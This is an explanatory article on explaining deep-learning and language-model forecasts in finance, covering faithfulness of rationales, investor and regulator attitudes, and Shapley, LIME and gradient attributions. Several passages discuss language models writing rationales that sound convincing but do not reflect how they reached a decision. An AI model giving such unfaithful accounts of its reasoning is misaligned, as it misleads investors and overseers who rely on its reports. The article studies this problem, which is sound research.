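# Explaining deep-learning forecasts in finance, and whether written reasons from language models make investment decisions more trustworthy

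## What counts as an explanation of a market forecast

Investors forecast returns, price swings and defaults to decide what to buy, what to sell and whom to lend to. The classic tool is a statistical formula that fits on one line, and anyone who can read it can see why it gave its answer. Deep neural networks take in far more information and often forecast better, but nobody can read the reason for a forecast from them as they can from a formula. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now forecast too, and can also write out a reason when asked. The research field of explainable AI tries to give an account of why a model produced a particular output, as numbers, a chart or text. Any such account is an explanation, but people expect quite different things from explanations, often without noticing.

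### What goes in and what comes out

*Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing* (Peng and Wang, 2026) describes a typical forecasting network. At the end of each month, the network takes in 161 numbers, called features, for each US stock. Of these, 153 describe the company, such as its total accruals (profit that has not yet arrived as cash), and eight describe the wider economy, such as the Treasury-bill rate. The network then outputs one number, the stock's expected return over the next month in excess of the return on a Treasury bill. For example, it forecasts the return for October 2023 from information that was public on September 30, 2023. The forecast can be written as f(X, θ), where X is the list of features and θ is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts to minimize the average squared difference between forecasts and past returns.

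If f were a linear formula, each feature would have one weight, and that weight would be the explanation, because it is the amount the forecast moves when the feature rises by one unit. A neural network puts layers of small calculating units between input and output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies all 161 features by its own weights and adds up the results. In a common design, it passes the sum on if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results. One of the smaller networks that Peng and Wang tried, with layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, has just under 6,000 weights, which anyone with the file can print.

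The printout does not help much, because the effect of one feature can depend on the others. Suppose a single unit computes twice the stock's recent return minus the company's debt ratio, and outputs zero whenever the result is negative. A higher recent return raises the output for a company with little debt, but may not change it for a company with heavy debt. After three layers, the effect of the recent return can depend on the other 159 features as well. Peng and Wang also average ten separately trained copies of each network, and their deepest networks have twenty layers. A model is a black box if a person cannot follow how it gets from inputs to output, even with full access to its numbers. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (Yeo, van der Heever and colleagues, 2023) contrasts black boxes with "white-box" models such as linear regressions and decision trees, which people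 can read but which frequently miss complex relationships in the data.

### Forecasters that write

A large language model is also a neural network, but a much larger one. It is trained to continue a text piece by piece, so its features are words, and it can work directly from headlines and company filings. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, gave GPT-4 one headline at a time and asked whether the news was good or bad for a named company's share price. The prompt required YES, NO or UNKNOWN on the first line and one short sentence of reasons on the next. One headline from December 2023 reported that the insurer Cigna had dropped its pursuit of a rival, Humana, and planned a big stock buyback. A commercial news-scoring tool rated this as good for Humana. GPT-4 answered NO and added that Humana's shares might lose the premium that investors expected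 from a takeover.

Later systems do more of the analyst's job. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) had a language model search the web each night and score about a thousand large US stocks from -5 to +5.

The sentence about the takeover premium is a rationale, an explanation in ordinary language that a language model writes to support a forecast or decision. Its economic reasoning is good and may well be why GPT-4 answered NO. But the prompt put the verdict first, so the written reason cannot have produced it, though both may come from the same computation inside the network. Lopez-Lira and Tang also tried putting the reasoning before the answer on 1,000 headlines and got very similar recommendations. That result is equally consistent with the model having worked out the reason in either order and with the written reason making no difference to its answer.

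### Plausible, true and faithful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished between plausible and faithful explanations, as most of the later literature does. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reports what produced the output. It also matters a good deal to investors whether the facts in the explanation are true. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) warns against confusing truth with faithfulness, because correct arguments for an answer may not be the ones the model used.

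An example with an invented company, Tarnbrook Pumps, shows how the three can differ. Last quarter the company's orders for industrial pumps rose 12% and it paid off a third of its debt. A language model receives Tarnbrook's filings, recent headlines and share price, and outputs "buy". Suppose the model outputs "buy" for any share quoted below ten dollars, whatever the filings contain. Suppose also that Tarnbrook recently merged every ten old shares into one, but the price feed still shows the old price of $9 instead of the real price of $90. The model might write any of these four rationales.

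| Rationale for "buy" | Plausible | Facts true | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders rose 12% and debt fell by a third. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Orders rose 40%. | Yes | No | No |
| Tarnbrook has 4,000 employees (it does). | No | Yes | No |
| The shares trade below ten dollars. | No | No | Yes |

The last three rows each have one property and lack the other two. The top row should worry an investor most, because a portfolio manager would find it plausible and a fact-checker would find it accurate, yet neither orders nor debt affected the forecast. The bottom row looks foolish, since a low price per share does not indicate value, but it is the only one of the four that would lead anyone to the broken price feed.

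A better model might actually weigh orders and debt and write the top rationale word for word. All three properties would then hold. But the two texts are identical, so a reader cannot tell which one is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise argue that researchers should not use human judgment to measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model would not need the explanation, and people who don't can only report whether it convinces them. Researchers instead change something, here the quoted price, and check whether the answer changes. These tests are indirect, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that they rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models.

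Testing whether people make better decisions with an explanation does not show whether the explanation describes how the model reached its forecast. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although every highlight misreports what the system did. An investor might reasonably want such a tool to warn of wrong forecasts, but its highlights would not explain how any forecast was made.

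Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves things out, and Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful one will probably never be found. They suggest asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, on a given kind of input. A rationale for Tarnbrook may be good enough for a portfolio manager if it names the two most influential inputs and omits forty minor ones, but not if it omits the share price.

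Many papers on language models call a text "faithful" when it sticks to the document the model was given. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers often confuse this with faithfulness to the model's own decision process. The top rationale in the table is faithful in the first sense, because it sticks entirely to Tarnbrook's filings. Here, "faithful" always refers to the decision process.

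Language models may do better on plausibility than on faithfulness, because developers commonly tune them on human ratings of their answers, and raters can see whether a reason sounds right but not whether the model used it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) conjectures that this training may work against faithful self-explanation. Experiments are needed to determine how far this holds for financial decisions.

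A faithful explanation offers less than many readers hope for, because it shows why the model produced a "buy" forecast but not why the shares will rise. In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, an influential comparison of such models, Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018) say that their improved predictions are only measurements and do not reveal economic mechanisms. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wenshuo Wang (2026) makes a parallel point about language models that predict human choices, which can predict well and give persuasive explanations without having identified a cause.

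### Trust and trustworthiness

Firms often want explanations so that people will trust the model. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) separates trust from trustworthiness, which this goal conflates. Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to rely on the system when something is at stake, while trustworthiness is the property of the system that would justify that attitude. A person's trust can easily fail to match the system's trustworthiness, because it also depends on the person's own expertise and personality.

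*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes trust as warranted if it results from trustworthiness, so that changing how trustworthy the model is would change how much people trust it. This suggests a rough test for Tarnbrook, which is to replace the model behind the "buy" with one that picks stocks at random and then writes equally polished paragraphs. If the portfolio manager's confidence doesn't change, it came from the prose. Too much trust in a model leads to misuse and too little leads to disuse, so an explanation helps only if it brings trust closer to what the model deserves, which sometimes means lowering it.

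Yeo and colleagues, in their list of goals for explainable finance, define trustworthiness as instilling trust in the people whom a model's decisions affect. By that definition, a persuasive explanation of a worthless forecast would be a success. It seems better to distinguish trustworthiness from trust, and to ask separately whether the forecast and the stated reasons deserve trust, because a model can forecast well without reporting its reasons faithfully, and vice versa.

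### Where an explanation comes from and how much it covers

Some models, such as a linear formula or a small decision tree, are readable by design and serve as their own explanation. For others, a separate step produces a post-hoc explanation after the output. The most familiar example in finance is Shapley-value methods, which divide a forecast among its features. Another is a second language model that receives a "buy" recommendation and writes a justification for it. Jacovi and Goldberg use a nearly identical case to show that an explanation can be plausible with no guarantee of faithfulness.

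Networks with a built-in readable stage lie between the two. *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns* (2025) presents one whose bottleneck approximates analysts' consensus figures, which investors already know how to discuss. A reader can look at these approximations as well as the final forecast. Jacovi and Goldberg would still treat such a design's readability as a claim that needs testing. Their example is attention, a component of language models that assigns a weight to each input word. Researchers took these weights as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on whether they reflect what drives the output.

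Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as why the model rated Tarnbrook a "buy" today. A global explanation covers the model's general behavior, such as a tendency to favor shares that look cheap. Yeo and colleagues observe that a person whose credit card application is rejected wants a local explanation, while developers and regulators mostly want a global one. Many accurate local explanations do not necessarily provide a global one. For example, a thousand rationales that each cite rising orders would not show what the model does when orders fall.

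### Why returns are a hard case

It is hard to judge the reasons for a stock return forecast by its results, because so little of the variation in returns is predictable. This may work better for many other forecasts. A mechanic who gives good reasons, for example, will usually be right about the engine.

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the out-of-sample R², which researchers calculate on data not used to train the model. In this literature, it is one minus the sum of squared forecast errors divided by the sum of squared returns. Perfect forecasts score 100%, and forecasting zero for every stock scores 0%. Gu and colleagues tested a range of methods on nearly 30,000 US stocks from 1957 to 2016. Their best methods, decision trees and neural networks, scored between 0.33% and 0.40% for monthly returns on individual stocks. Peng and Wang later reported averages of a similar size, between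 0.09% and 0.33%, for their groups of networks, using a somewhat different measure that drops extreme forecasts and rescales the rest. Gu and colleagues explain the low scores by noting that in an efficient market, where prices already reflect what investors know, most of the remaining movement comes from news that nobody could forecast.

By a rough calculation, if forecasts and returns both follow bell curves centered on zero, a model with an R² of 0.40% gets the direction of a stock's monthly return right about 52 times in 100. A sound reason would then be followed by a loss about 48 times in 100, and an unsound one by a gain about half the time. If Tarnbrook falls 8% after the "buy", the portfolio manager therefore learns almost nothing about whether the rationale was sound. A 52% record would need about 2,400 independent calls to be two standard errors above chance, and calls on stocks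 in the same month are not independent.

Such slight skill can still be profitable, because an investor can apply it across hundreds of stocks and let the noise average out, but it doesn't show that the reason given for any one forecast is right. In Chen and Pu's live experiment, the twenty stocks that their model scored highest gained about 50% from April 2025 to January 2026, while the index gained 26%. Yet across all of the roughly 156,000 daily scores, the correlation with the next day's return was zero to two decimal places. The model scored nearly every company consistently when Chen and Pu repeated the same question many times, but for most companies the scores did not help predict the next day's return.

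Jackson Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six language models as trading agents, with 91 runs in all, over one rising, one falling and one crashing US market. The models that traded regularly bought the stocks with the most positive news, which is a respectable reason to buy. But the news score had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with the stocks' returns relative to the market over the next five days. In further runs with two of the models, the agents earned as much when Wang removed their headlines. Luck also had a large effect, as two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

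*Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) argues that returns often look less predictable than they are. A model that learns from limited data falls short of the best possible forecast, and the paper derives a lower bound on the gap. A low measured R² may therefore partly reflect the shortage of data. If this is right, future models may predict returns better, but today's reasons are no easier to grade, because the investor holding the Tarnbrook rationale has to judge the model that wrote it at the accuracy that model actually reaches.

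## Why investors and supervisors hesitate over models they cannot explain

An investor can judge a model by its returns alone, without considering its reasons, only over a period long enough for good and bad luck to roughly cancel out. For most investment strategies, that is longer than clients are willing to wait.

### How long a track record takes

Investors commonly measure a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average yearly return in excess of Treasury bills divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. The standard deviation measures how much the excess return varies from year to year. A strategy that beats Treasury bills by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, which is roughly the US stock market's long-run ratio.

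If each year's result is independent of the others, the average over n years has a standard error of 10/√n points. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the t-statistic, which measures how far the record stands from zero skill:

t = Sharpe ratio × √years

Researchers conventionally want a t-statistic of about 2 before they rule out luck. Because t is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs a 16-year record. A ratio of 1 would need four years, and a ratio of 0.25 would need 64. Even after 16 years, t would be 2 only on average, so about half of strategies this good would still fall short.

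Cliff Asness co-founded AQR Capital Management, a firm that picks investments by statistical rules. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Cliff Asness on Marvel vs. DC*, he explains that when he says a strategy "works", he means it works two years out of three, with horrible streaks in between. If annual returns follow a bell curve, that success rate implies a Sharpe ratio of about 0.43, and it would take nearly 22 years of returns to reach a t-statistic of 2.

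Clients usually start asking questions after a loss, when returns take just as long to show whether a strategy works. Over five years, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 will trail Treasury bills about 13% of the time, while a broken strategy, with a true ratio of zero, will do so half the time. A client who was 90% sure the strategy worked should therefore still be about 70% sure after it has trailed bills over five years. Few clients are that patient, and Asness complains that many talk themselves out of a strategy at the wrong moment.

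Managers can shorten the wait by simulating a strategy on decades of old data, but they can also simulate many strategies and keep the best. Of 1,000 worthless strategies, about 23 would reach a t-statistic of 2 by luck. To guard against this, AQR tried to give about equal weight to a rule's results and to whether the rule made sense, Asness told the podcast The Long View in 2025. He would not bet on the old rule of buying or selling stocks according to which league's team won the Super Bowl, however well it had done.

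A reason also gives the client something to check besides returns. Suppose a manager says that a fund lost money because it owns cheap shares, which have done badly everywhere. The client can compare the fund with others that buy cheap shares, and can look up whether those shares have become even cheaper relative to the rest. If the manager can only say that a neural network chose the portfolio, the client can't make these checks. But if the stated reason is not faithful to the network's computation, and the portfolio was a bet on something else, the checks could mislead the client into feeling reassured.

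### Losses that someone has to justify

Bloomberg's *The Massive Hedge Fund Betting on AI* (2017) describes how this worry delayed an early machine-learning fund. Around 2012, engineers at AHL, the computer-driven trading unit of the London firm Man Group, built a system that found profitable strategies on its own. Man Group normally moved its most promising ideas from testing to real money within weeks, but the engineers could not explain this system's trades. Luke Ellis, then on the executive committee and later chief executive, thought big clients would never accept "I can't tell you why" after the firm had lost some of their money. The system stayed in testing until 2014.

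A portfolio manager, Nick Granger, then gave the system a small sum, and more after each profit. By 2015 it was earning about half the profits of one of Man Group's biggest funds while controlling only a small part of the assets. Clients rushed to invest, and that fund's assets more than quintupled in under four years. But they invested after gains, so the episode does not show how they would react to an unexplained loss, which was what had worried Ellis. Man Group also had people review unusual trades before the system made them, and engineers had what Bloomberg calls an autopsy tool to work out afterwards why it had made certain decisions.

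The manager's job is also at stake. In the Excess Returns podcast's *Full Transcript*, Asness imagines a professional who accepts the mathematical case for spreading investments across countries but won't act on it. This person would probably be forgiven for five years of losses at home that everyone else shared, but would be fired for five years of losses abroad while competitors prospered. Asness calls the loss abroad an unconventional loss, and says that investors find this kind harder to endure even when the strategy later recovers. A model that trades on patterns nobody else has noticed seems likely to lose money in this way, and the manager would have no familiar explanation to offer.

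Managers disagree about how much opacity to accept. Martin Lueck, a co-founder of the hedge fund firm Aspect Capital, would not be comfortable investing in a strategy whose sources of return are unclear, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant veteran cautions against full AI control in hedge fund trading*. He helped build AHL's early systems and left in the 1990s partly because he found its models too much of a black box. He is happy for language models to organize data and run analyses, but wants people to form the hypotheses.

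Asness was once skeptical of machine learning, but by April 2025 it powered about a fifth of the trading signals in AQR's flagship multi-strategy fund, according to Bloomberg Law's *AQR Bets on Machine Learning as Asness Becomes AI Believer* (2025). He says the firm has "partially surrendered" to the machines, and objects that one article dropped the word "partially". AQR's researchers still choose the ingredients, such as a preference for cheap or profitable companies, and machine learning helps set how much weight each one gets. After a bad year, a manager using this design could presumably tell a client that cheap shares had done badly, but would find it harder to explain why the fund held so many of them.

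### Preferring one's own judgment

Some of this reluctance is algorithm aversion, people's refusal to use an algorithm even when they can see that their own decisions, or an expert's, are no better. Experiments have found that people forgive an occasional error in themselves or in an expert more readily than in an algorithm. This aversion is probably strong in investing, because even a good return forecast is wrong nearly half the time.

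Filiz and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithm Aversion as an Obstacle in the Establishment of Robo Advisors*, tested this on 160 students at a German university. Each student made four investment decisions and could hand any of them to a robo-adviser, a program that invests on a customer's behalf. In the first task, the student chose two shares, which could come from the same company or from two different ones. Each company was equally likely to pay a dividend of 8 or nothing, independently of the other. The student's payment was the dividend divided by the portfolio's variance, a measure of its risk. Holding one share of each company instead of two of the same halves the variance, which doubles the expected payment. In the last two tasks, the companies' dividends rose and fell together, so mixing them no longer helped, and the best choice was to hold only the steadier share.

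The robo-adviser chose the best portfolio every time, and students read in the instructions that it used all the relevant information optimally. They delegated 40% of their decisions to it (258 of 640). The 53 students who never delegated found the best portfolio 42% of the time and had an expected payment of €6.36, compared with €8.13 for the 34 who always delegated. Students who decided for themselves did worst on the tasks with linked dividends, where they found the best portfolio 28% of the time.

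Filiz and colleagues also tested whether having to justify a decision changes this. Half the students invested for another participant, knowing that this person would learn who was responsible and might ask for an explanation. These students delegated 39.7% of their decisions to the program, which could not be beaten, against 40.9% among students investing for themselves, a difference well within chance. They took more care with the decisions they kept, choosing the best portfolio in 41% of them, against 30% in the other group.

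The experiment is good evidence that people turn down an excellent algorithm, but weaker evidence that they do so because it is unexplained. The experimenters told the students that the program was optimal but showed them no past record or worked example, which put them in much the same position as a client who hears that a black box performs well. But every student got the same description, so the result cannot show whether a fuller one would have raised the 40%. Testing that requires experiments that add an explanation and measure the response. The students also could not choose a human adviser, and some may simply have wanted to make the decision themselves, at an expected cost of less than two euros.

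### Whether investors avoid AI funds

Investors with real money at stake may behave differently from students. The broadest evidence on this comes from *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* by Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026). They used a language model to sort more than 116,000 disclosures that US investment advisers had filed with the securities regulator, and classified the strategy descriptions of 7,896 hedge funds in a similar way. They counted a fund as AI-driven only if its description explicitly mentioned AI techniques for making predictions and trading signals.

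Such funds are still rare. *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the paper, reports that they made up 2.7% of the sample's hedge funds in 2023 and held about $12 billion in assets in 2024. They held between 1.2% and 1.4% of all US hedge fund assets from 2022 to 2024, so the average AI-driven fund was about half the size of the average hedge fund. They may be smaller because clients are reluctant to invest in them or because the funds are newer.

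Before 2017, AI-driven funds beat other funds by about half a percentage point a month. After that, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, even for funds that had adopted AI early. The data begin in 2005, so a client who insisted on seeing 16 years of returns from one fund would not have had that proof until after the advantage had disappeared.

The average correlation between the returns of two AI-driven funds was also low, at 0.021, against 0.124 for other funds in the same strategy category. This helps investors spread risk across several funds, but it also makes a loss harder to diagnose, because a client whose AI-driven fund is losing money learns almost nothing from how the others are doing.

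Chen and colleagues found no evidence that investors put extra money into funds merely because they disclosed using AI, without good returns. Indifference to the disclosure, or a mix of keen and wary clients who cancel each other out, would explain this at least as well as distrust of black boxes. Distrust would mean that a fund disclosing AI attracted less money than an otherwise similar fund with the same returns. Some funds that disclose AI explain their models well and others don't, so investors' response to the disclosure reveals little about how much they value explanations.

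Investors seem willing to do without an explanation while they are making money, which gives some support to the idea that they are indifferent to it. Man Group's clients did not hold back when returns were good, and neither have investors in China. Hedgeweek's *AI powered quant funds attract billions as Chinese investors shift* reports record inflows to funds that trade by statistical models, including one that raised the equivalent of $384 million in under two hours. The year before, such funds that only bought shares and did not bet against any had returned 44.7%, over 20 percentage points more than funds run on human judgment. Investors may still become averse to unexplained models after losses, which the evidence on inflows does not test.

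Surveys have produced contradictory answers on whether finance leaders would accept AI that doesn't explain its answers. In July, Davison (2026), in *As AI expands, finance leaders demand transparency*, reported on a survey of more than 2,000 senior finance decision-makers for the accounting software company Sage. Of those surveyed, 71% would turn down a tool that was right 99% of the time if it gave no reasons for its answers. Three months later, Gibson (2026), in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*, reported on a survey of 300 banking leaders for the software companies SAS and Microsoft. Of these, 63% were willing to use a black-box model if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one.

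The same person could give both answers, because only the bankers were told what they would gain by giving up the explanation. Finance departments also deal with invoices and accounts, where one wrong entry in a hundred is a serious fault, and no forecaster of stock returns comes close to 99% accuracy. The sponsors also have products to sell, since Sage promotes what it calls "glass box" AI and SAS sells software for managing risk and compliance. Both surveys asked about hypothetical choices with no consequences for the respondents, so they are very weak evidence of what investors would do.

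### What supervisors ask for

Supervisors cannot wait to see a model's returns, because their job is to catch bad models before they cause losses. Firms also have legal duties that apply regardless of returns. In the European Union, for example, a firm that gives investment advice must be able to show that its recommendation suits the particular client.

Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) argue in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, that if nobody can follow a model, nobody can critically assess its results, and an insurer might underprice a risk for years without noticing. Existing rules on managing models assume explainability, though most do not mention it. Under these rules, directors should understand the models well enough to question them, and independent validators should be able to judge whether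 a design is sound. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that the rules make explainability matter most for the models that lack it, because firms must examine riskier models more closely and a model that is hard to explain will tend to count as riskier.

Firms find it harder to explain a model they bought from someone else. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, about half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because outside suppliers had provided it. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a supplier's model unfit for use if the firm does not fully understand it.

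Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more lenient and suggest letting firms use a complex model that falls somewhat short on explainability, provided that it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the firm would test the model's stability often, keep people in charge of it, build in automatic cut-offs for extreme situations and be ready to stop using it quickly. When banks use such models to calculate their required capital, supervisors could restrict the models to certain kinds of risk or set a minimum for the result. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also warn that a language model's reasoning can look human without reflecting how the model reached its conclusion, so a written rationale would not make up for the shortfall in explainability.

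This bargain suits lending better than investing. A bank with a hundred thousand loans soon sees whether a new model predicts defaults better than the old one. But suppose a black-box trading strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.7 and a readable one has a ratio of 0.5, and their annual returns each have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and a correlation of 0.5. The black box is ahead by 2 points a year on average, but the gap has a standard deviation of 10 points, so it would take about 100 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. An investment firm could therefore rarely prove the better performance that is supposed to justify using a model it cannot explain.

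US banking agencies have since chosen a lighter approach. On April 17, 2026, they replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, which they expect to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. When validators cannot easily assess the theory behind a model, the guidance suggests measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models as more practical alternatives, so an explanation is one of several ways to show that a model is sound.

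A footnote excludes generative AI, which includes language models that write text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, from the guidance as too new and fast-changing. The guidance therefore covers a neural network that outputs a probability of default but not a language model that writes "buy" and a paragraph of reasons, so each bank has to work out its own controls for the language model. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), its bulletin announcing the guidance, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) promised a request for information about banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds. The OCC also withdrew its handbook on models, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited for its instruction to check whether a model is explainable enough for its particular use.

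European regulators have so far found little use of AI in investment decisions. *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), draws on 728 responses that ESMA and national regulators gathered from firms in the third quarter of 2025. The firms described 836 uses of AI, mostly drafting, summarizing and processing data. Only 54 were in portfolio risk management, portfolio optimization, trading or robo-advice. Fear of black boxes may partly explain why there were so few, but firms also reported poor data, compliance burdens and a lack of skilled staff, and a third of them had ten employees or fewer. ESMA lists explainability and black-box problems among the main risks, but considers the existing rules adequate for now.

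People who agree that a model needs explaining may still want different explanations. CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025), from the professional body for investment analysts, distinguishes six groups of users. Under its scheme, the portfolio manager considering the "buy" on Tarnbrook Pumps would get a quick chart of what drove the forecast, and the risk team would get a test of how the forecast holds up in a market crash. The compliance officer would get a documented trail, and the retail client a few plain sentences about whether the shares suit them. The developers would want to find faults in the model, and the internal auditors would want to compare its decisions with those of human analysts. CFA Institute also warns that users often trust AI outputs and the accompanying explanations without examining either, which is the opposite problem to algorithm aversion.

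## Attributing a forecast to its inputs

The chart that a portfolio manager receives with a forecast usually shows an attribution, which divides the forecast into amounts credited to each feature. This is easy with a linear formula. If the formula adds 3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of expected return for every 10% by which a share is cheaper than average, and Tarnbrook Pumps is 20% cheaper, then cheapness gets credit for 6 basis points. A neural network has no such fixed rates, so researchers have devised several ways to divide up its forecasts, and these can disagree even on tiny examples.

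### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Suppose a network uses two features, value and momentum, to forecast that Tarnbrook's shares will beat Treasury bills by 20 basis points next month. Value measures how cheap the shares are relative to the company's profits and assets, and momentum measures how much they have risen over the past year. An analyst hides each feature in turn and records the new forecast.

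| Features the model knows | Forecast (basis points) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Value | 5 |
| Momentum | 10 |
| Value and momentum | 20 |

The first row is the baseline, the model's forecast when it has no information about the company, so the attribution has to divide the other 18 points between value and momentum. Value adds 3 points if it is included first (5 − 2), but 10 if momentum is already included (20 − 10). Momentum adds 8 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a total among contributors, averages each input's contribution over every possible order. Value gets (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5 points and momentum gets (8 + 15)/2 = 11.5, which sum to 18.

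On its own, value adds 3 points and momentum adds 8, or 11 in total. The remaining 7 points are an interaction, which the model adds only when its inputs show that the shares are both cheap and rising. The Shapley rule splits the interaction equally, so value gets 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 points and momentum gets 8 + 3.5 = 11.5. The chart does not show how much of each total comes from the interaction. A model that simply added 6.5 points for value and 11.5 for momentum would produce the same chart, although given value alone, it would forecast 8.5 points instead of 5.

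For any number of features, the credit for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out feature i. v(S) is the model's forecast using only the features in S, so the second bracket is the change in the forecast when feature i is added to S. The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which the features in S, and no others, come before i. With two features, S is either empty or contains the other feature, and each case has a weight of one half.

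Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this rule together with several existing methods under the name SHAP. They proved that, among methods that give each feature an amount and add the amounts up, only Shapley values have three properties. The amounts sum exactly to the forecast, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every group. These properties suit an auditor who needs to account for every basis point. But the proof takes v(S) as given, so someone still has to decide how to calculate the model's forecast when features are left out.

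Most networks cannot run with a feature missing, so the software fills in the hidden feature with values from other companies and averages the resulting forecasts. It can draw these values from all companies or only from those that resemble Tarnbrook on the features the model knows. Suppose a network uses the price-to-earnings ratio and ignores the price-to-book ratio, but the two always rise and fall together. Price-to-book gets no credit if the software draws from all companies, but half the credit if it draws from similar ones, because knowing price-to-book reveals the other ratio. The first method suits someone who wants to know what the network computes, but it feeds the network combinations of features that no real company has. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the second method but suggest simplifying the calculation by assuming that features are independent, which amounts to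 the first method.

The exact calculation also takes far too long, because a model with 161 features, like the one Peng and Wang describe, has about 3 × 10⁴⁸ possible groups of features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so a fast exact method for every model is very unlikely to exist. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 algorithms that differ in how they remove features and how they shorten the sum. Some work on any model and sample a limited number of groups, while others use the structure of one kind of model. Deep SHAP, for example, calculates the credit within small parts of a neural network and passes it backward, layer by layer, to the inputs.

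Merging features also saves time. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete, 2025) describes Vector SHAP, which treats all past values of one variable as a single feature, and WindowSHAP, which groups consecutive days into one feature. Merging can also make the explanation more useful, since an analyst is more likely to care about the overall effect of interest rates than about the effect of the interest rate five months ago.

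### Fitting a simple formula nearby

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, approximates a model with a simple formula that only needs to be accurate near one input. To explain a model's score for a headline, LIME creates thousands of altered versions by deleting random words, and records the model's score for each. It then fits a linear formula with only a few terms to these scores, giving more weight to versions closer to the original, and uses the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

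The same procedure works on the four Tarnbrook forecasts. If the complete version has a weight of 1, each version with one hidden feature has a weight of 1/2, and the version with both hidden has a weight of 1/4, the best-fitting formula credits value with 7.7 points and momentum with 12.7. These sum to about 20.3, more than the 18 to be explained, because versions in which most of the interaction is still present get more weight. Different weights would give different credits. Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make this regression return the Shapley values. Their method, Kernel SHAP, works on any model.

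LIME requires fairly little computation. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered versions of an input to explain a prediction by a model made of 1,000 decision trees, in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by a deep image network took about ten minutes. LIME is most useful when a person can see at once that a word should not matter. In one of their examples, a model distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A model that reads financial news could similarly learn to rely on a news agency's standard footer.

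If the model's output changes direction sharply even near the input being explained, no linear formula will describe it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing the result to the user. With price histories, it is also unclear which ones count as close to each other. García-García and colleagues warn that adding random noise can create economically impossible data, and that the explanation can change drastically from one day to the next even though the model has not changed.

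### Following the gradient

Anyone with access to a network's weights can use one backward pass to calculate its gradient, which is the rate at which the forecast changes as each feature rises slightly. But a gradient only measures the effect of a small change from a feature's current value, while an attribution has to account for the whole change from the baseline. Suppose the forecast rises with momentum until a share has gained 20%, and then levels off. For a share that has gained 50%, the gradient for momentum is zero, even though momentum has raised the forecast.

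Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, fixed this with integrated gradients. The user chooses a baseline input x′, such as an average company. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has moved:

creditᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

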